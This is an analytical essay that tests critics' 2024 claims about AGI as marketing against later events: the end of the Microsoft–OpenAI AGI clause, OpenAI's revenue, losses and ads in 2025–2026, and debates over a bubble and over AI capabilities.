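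The argument became urgent because OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, possibly to prepare for a stock-market listing, and needed Microsoft's consent. GeekWire reported testimony that Microsoft had at one time supplied 98 percent of the for-profit company's capital and had effective approval rights over major transactions, but had never rejected a request. The Decoder reports that Microsoft withheld its approval for the restructuring and threatened to let the talks stall, while rumours spread that OpenAI was considering a complaint about anti-competitive behaviour.

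Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted to keep the clause and reduce the 20 percent of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, so the definition may also have affected what Microsoft's researchers could work on. One proposed compromise was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant and even vaguer goal.

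During these talks, Wired reported that OpenAI had not published an internal research paper, known as Five Levels, that sorted AI systems into stages of general ability. A public scale could have been awkward for OpenAI if it wanted to declare AGI, because Microsoft could have held it to that scale. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back because of the deal. Companies leave papers unpublished for many reasons, so this is poor evidence of motive. But because the clause made the definition of AGI worth billions of dollars, any research OpenAI did on how to define it was also potential evidence in a contract dispute.

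### How the clause ended

On 28 October 2025 the companies settled. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. The announcement didn't name the experts, explain who would choose them, or give the definition they would apply.

The announcement also made AGI matter less. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It could now pursue AGI on its own, which fits the Journal's report of an earlier ban. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its revenue share. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that Microsoft's rights to model weights would end on the same terms, but OpenAI had listed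 the weights among what Microsoft would keep.

Microsoft also exchanged its capped claim on profits for about 27 percent of the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion. That was already more than the old cap, which had reached somewhere between $104 billion and $110 billion by then, and the stake's value could keep growing. The old profit test was based on the most that investors could take out, so it makes little sense now that there is no maximum. The companies may have rewritten the test, but they haven't published a replacement.

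When OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, in February 2026, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" since October (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, on 27 April, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) changed the terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

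Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead "as far as I can tell", and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are very likely right about the money and the exclusivity, since neither now depends on AGI. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it also doesn't mention the confidential research methods, so a small part of the clause could survive until 2030.

The companies announced this as Musk's trial was beginning, so the public could read the 2019 definition only after the companies had stopped relying on it for anything large. The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). It didn't settle what the contract meant.

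### A lure that left out the prize

The contract is much more direct evidence of a commercial use for AGI than the dates and wording of press releases, which Merchant had to rely on. While the clause was in force, Altman's statements that AGI was near also had implications for how long Microsoft's rights would last, so investors and reporters had good reason to discount them. But the contract contradicts Merchant's claim that by 2024 AGI had become purely a marketing term, because the term also affected who could use OpenAI's technology.

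The contract also fits badly with the idea that OpenAI used AGI to lure investors. In 2019 Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, was paying for whatever OpenAI made short of AGI, and the contract excluded AGI itself. OpenAI had already advised investors, in a 2018 term sheet described in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

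Merchant could reply that this is a good sales pitch. A warning that the product may abolish money makes it sound extremely powerful, and giving up a right that nobody expects to use isn't much of a sacrifice. The terms partly support him. In March 2019 Altman told Musk that the first investors understood "they should never expect a profit", and four months later Microsoft negotiated the right to make twenty times its money. So the clause may well have mattered little to Microsoft at the start, but by 2025 Microsoft was holding up the restructuring of OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion, partly to get rid of the clause.

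The clause's later history is better evidence for Merchant. OpenAI had presented the clause as protecting the public from one company controlling AGI. Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring, which left OpenAI with few good options, and OpenAI did resist for months. But it eventually gave up most of this safeguard against Microsoft in a deal with Microsoft that let it restructure.

Amazon's investment comes closer to what Merchant describes. The Daily Star, citing The Information, reported that a large part of the money Amazon promised in February 2026 could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. AGI would then bring OpenAI money, whereas under the Microsoft contract it would have taken rights away from Microsoft. But Amazon would pay only once AGI was achieved, while Merchant's argument is about investors who pay for the promise of it. Since going public would also be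 enough, Amazon may never have to decide what AGI is.

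## How has the argument fared since the episode was recorded?

In November 2024, Merchant's report put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $3.4 billion and its valuation at $157 billion. Two years later, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It was still spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

### Revenue and losses

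Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it can far exceed what a growing company has taken in. But OpenAI's full-year revenue also rose steeply, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

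The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) that more than 100 million users now pay OpenAI. That is roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users. More than 2 million businesses also use ChatGPT, twice as many as a year before, according to *The Participation Economy* (2026), OpenAI's policy paper for G20 ministers. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most of its revenue came from business customers, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

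So the claim that OpenAI has no business model is now wrong in the ordinary sense, since people and companies pay it for software. The speakers' doubts hold up much better on profit. OpenAI's losses have kept growing, though more slowly than its sales:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $21 billion | $1.61 |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
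| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The 2026 loss figures come from documents the Wall Street Journal saw, as reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. These figures exclude what OpenAI pays its staff in shares, which 金融界 puts at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Including it brings that quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

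The total loss for 2025 was also larger than the table suggests. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and fierce critic of the industry, saw audited accounts that put it at about $38.5 billion (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Subtracting revenue from the $34 billion of spending leaves a loss of only $21 billion, so the rest must come from something other than running the company.

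OpenAI's losses don't show that no company can profit from this business. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, Dina reports. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look bigger by comparison but should have little effect on its loss.

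OpenAI's growth has become less certain. At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what it had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The sources largely blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had picked up in the summer after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, as Deutscher noted in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

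These swings count against Merchant's argument that AGI helps to sell business software. If managers were buying mainly because of a story about AGI, one weak model shouldn't have mattered so much. They seem to care more about what the models can do and how much they cost, since OpenAI's aggressive price cuts also helped.

OpenAI has also made "time-discounted revenue" its guiding measure ahead of a stock-market listing planned for 2027, according to a memo by Brockman that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Discounting normally makes money count for less the later it arrives. In 2019 Altman asked investors to wait for a machine that would work out how to repay them, and a payoff that distant would count for very little under this measure.

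### Advertising in ChatGPT

In December 2024 the hosts brought up a Financial Times story about OpenAI exploring advertising, and OpenAI did begin showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. On 31 August the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, less than 200 days after their launch.

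That is fast growth, but it comes to only about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. The ads may not work very well either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results.

The turn to advertising makes the 2019 plan look a little silly, because OpenAI didn't need a superhuman machine to think of selling ads. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, summarised that plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money." When OpenAI was reportedly getting into advertising, shopping links and porn, he joked that this was what a language model trained on the internet would come up with.

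### What companies get for their money

Merchant also thought automation software for companies was a doubtful bet. It has sold well for OpenAI, but it's harder to tell whether it pays off for the customers.

On 11 August 2026 OpenAI published a 69-page study of how companies use ChatGPT. It found no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used AI, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*. The study measured use by counting messages and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

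The study shows only that companies with more revenue per employee didn't go on to use AI more heavily, once the researchers had controlled for other differences. It doesn't show that the tools are useless, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. To find out whether the tools raise revenue, OpenAI would have to track sales after companies adopted them, and compare those companies with similar ones that didn't adopt them.

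Forlini finds it odd that OpenAI didn't extend the study to later sales. She also points out that OpenAI employed three of the five authors and paid the other two, both academics, as contractors. Their ties to the company are a reason to be cautious about the study's favorable findings, but they also make it less likely that the authors hid good news about revenue.

OpenAI admits in *The Participation Economy* that there is a gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people and businesses get from them. The paper cites an experiment with 6,000 office workers in which AI cut the time they spent on email by about three hours a week but made no significant difference to their time in meetings. That is a lot of time, but an employer gains only if people do something useful with it.

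The hosts were partly right about demand, for a short while. In their December 2025 episode, Hanna and Bender (2025) read out a headline from The Economist saying that the use of AI wasn't soaring as investors had expected. "We told them so," Bender said. OpenAI's study shows that total use by companies was indeed almost flat from October to December 2025, but use rose sharply from January 2026.

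The speakers now have better evidence for Merchant's 2024 claim that AGI appeals to managers who want to cut labour costs. He had not quoted any such manager, but *Working 9 to Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) provides a close example. In March 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, co-wrote an essay describing Block as a company built as an "intelligence", or "mini AGI". Block had just laid off about 4,000 people, some 40 percent of its staff.

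Bender argues that Block wanted to raise its share price and that AI never really does the work of the people who leave. A memo about layoffs at Meta supports part of her argument, though "never" is too strong. Meta's head of personnel said the cuts were meant to make the company more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making", which Bender takes to mean that Meta was cutting jobs to pay for data centres. The Block essay is a good example of executives using AGI to justify a smaller workforce, but it isn't evidence that the idea of AGI led them to buy anything from OpenAI.

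### Is it a bubble?

Merchant's report cited an estimate by the venture-capital firm Sequoia that the AI industry needed to earn $600 billion a year to justify its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $118 billion a year, or about a fifth of that, if Anthropic's third quarter is scaled up to a full year. In 2024, their combined revenue was a very small share of Sequoia's figure.

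But the companies are also spending far more now. Meta planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on AI in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, according to the lawsuit that Bender and Hanna discuss. By July, OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, Deutscher reports. That is about 13 years of revenue at its current rate. Sequoia's gap may be wider now than when Merchant wrote about it.

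The best evidence against a bubble is that OpenAI's sales have grown faster than its valuation. Investors valued the company at about 46 times its annualised revenue in 2024 and now value it at 25 times. If storytelling alone were driving up the valuation, the ratio should have risen. Landymore reports that Anthropic also raised $81 billion on the open market in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

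There are warning signs too. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Even if it succeeds, the money won't last long if OpenAI burns through $40 billion in 2027, as projected in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), though the site calls the projections unverified. According to Landymore, the company reported annualised revenue in October that was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier.

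Merchant's point that Microsoft stood to profit from nearly any outcome now applies to other backers. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. All three sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in OpenAI than it looks.

Zitron was among the first to call AI a bubble, and he defended that view in a debate with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The introduction to Bateman and Zitron (2025) describes an investment mania that could produce vast wealth or crash the American stock market. A year later, neither has clearly happened. Prices have continued to rise, so anyone who expected a crash by now was wrong, but this doesn't refute predictions without a date.

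A crash wouldn't show that AI doesn't work, either. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet went on to do much of what its promoters had promised.

### What AI can do now

The speakers treated very powerful AI as science fiction, and that view has held up less well than anything they said about money. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten hard, unsolved problems in mathematics. Deutscher reports that in November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, after its engineers had used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser.

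Neither achievement shows that OpenAI has built AGI as its charter defines it. But Bender objected in 2024 to Altman's phrase "as we get closer". Since Altman used it, machines have come a lot closer to passing human intelligence, at least in mathematics and security research.

The hosts, Bender and Hanna, have since published a book called *The AI Con* and haven't softened their position. In April 2025 they discussed AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AGI arrives by that year. In their description of the episode, *AGI* (2025), they call AI 2027 "an elaborate science fiction scenario". In November 2026 they were still complaining about "'AI safety' grifters" in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026).

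They made their most careful case in December 2025, against a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many others. The paper is the most direct answer to critics who say AGI is too vague to be an engineering goal, and Bender guessed that Hendrycks and his co-authors had heard that complaint. The paper defined AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

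Hanna and Bender reject the idea of putting intelligence on a scale, which they trace to eugenics. Bender's more useful objection is that psychologists designed these tests for people, and a test that measures something in a person may measure something else, or nothing much, in a machine. In one of the paper's memory tests, the system has to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. Bender jokes that her own few lines of code for this task must be 1 percent AGI. Hanna adds that study guides for the history exam used in the paper are online, so a good score may show only that a model trained on them.

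This objection is strong against exam scores but weak against the results of 2026. A study guide can't contain the answer to a problem nobody has solved. The validity of a psychological test also doesn't matter when the proof is correct or the browser flaw is real, because mathematicians and engineers can use the result whatever it implies about the machine's mind.

When OpenAI's mathematics came up in August 2026, Bender and Hanna didn't dispute the solutions. They read out a Scientific American article in which mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct for combining other people's recent work without citing it. The accusation fits the standard Bender set for researchers in 2024. It is a serious complaint about OpenAI's conduct and its claim that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade, but it is very different from the earlier argument that the technology was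 science fiction.

Hanna also raised the contract with Microsoft in the December 2025 episode. She suspected that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to distance themselves from the companies' $100 billion definition, and called both definitions silly.

Better models don't settle whether talk of AGI worked as marketing, because a company can advertise something it is really building. In 2026 customers can try a model before they pay for it, and OpenAI's sales depend on what they find. OpenAI's investors in 2019 had no such product to try, so they had to rely much more on what Altman told them.
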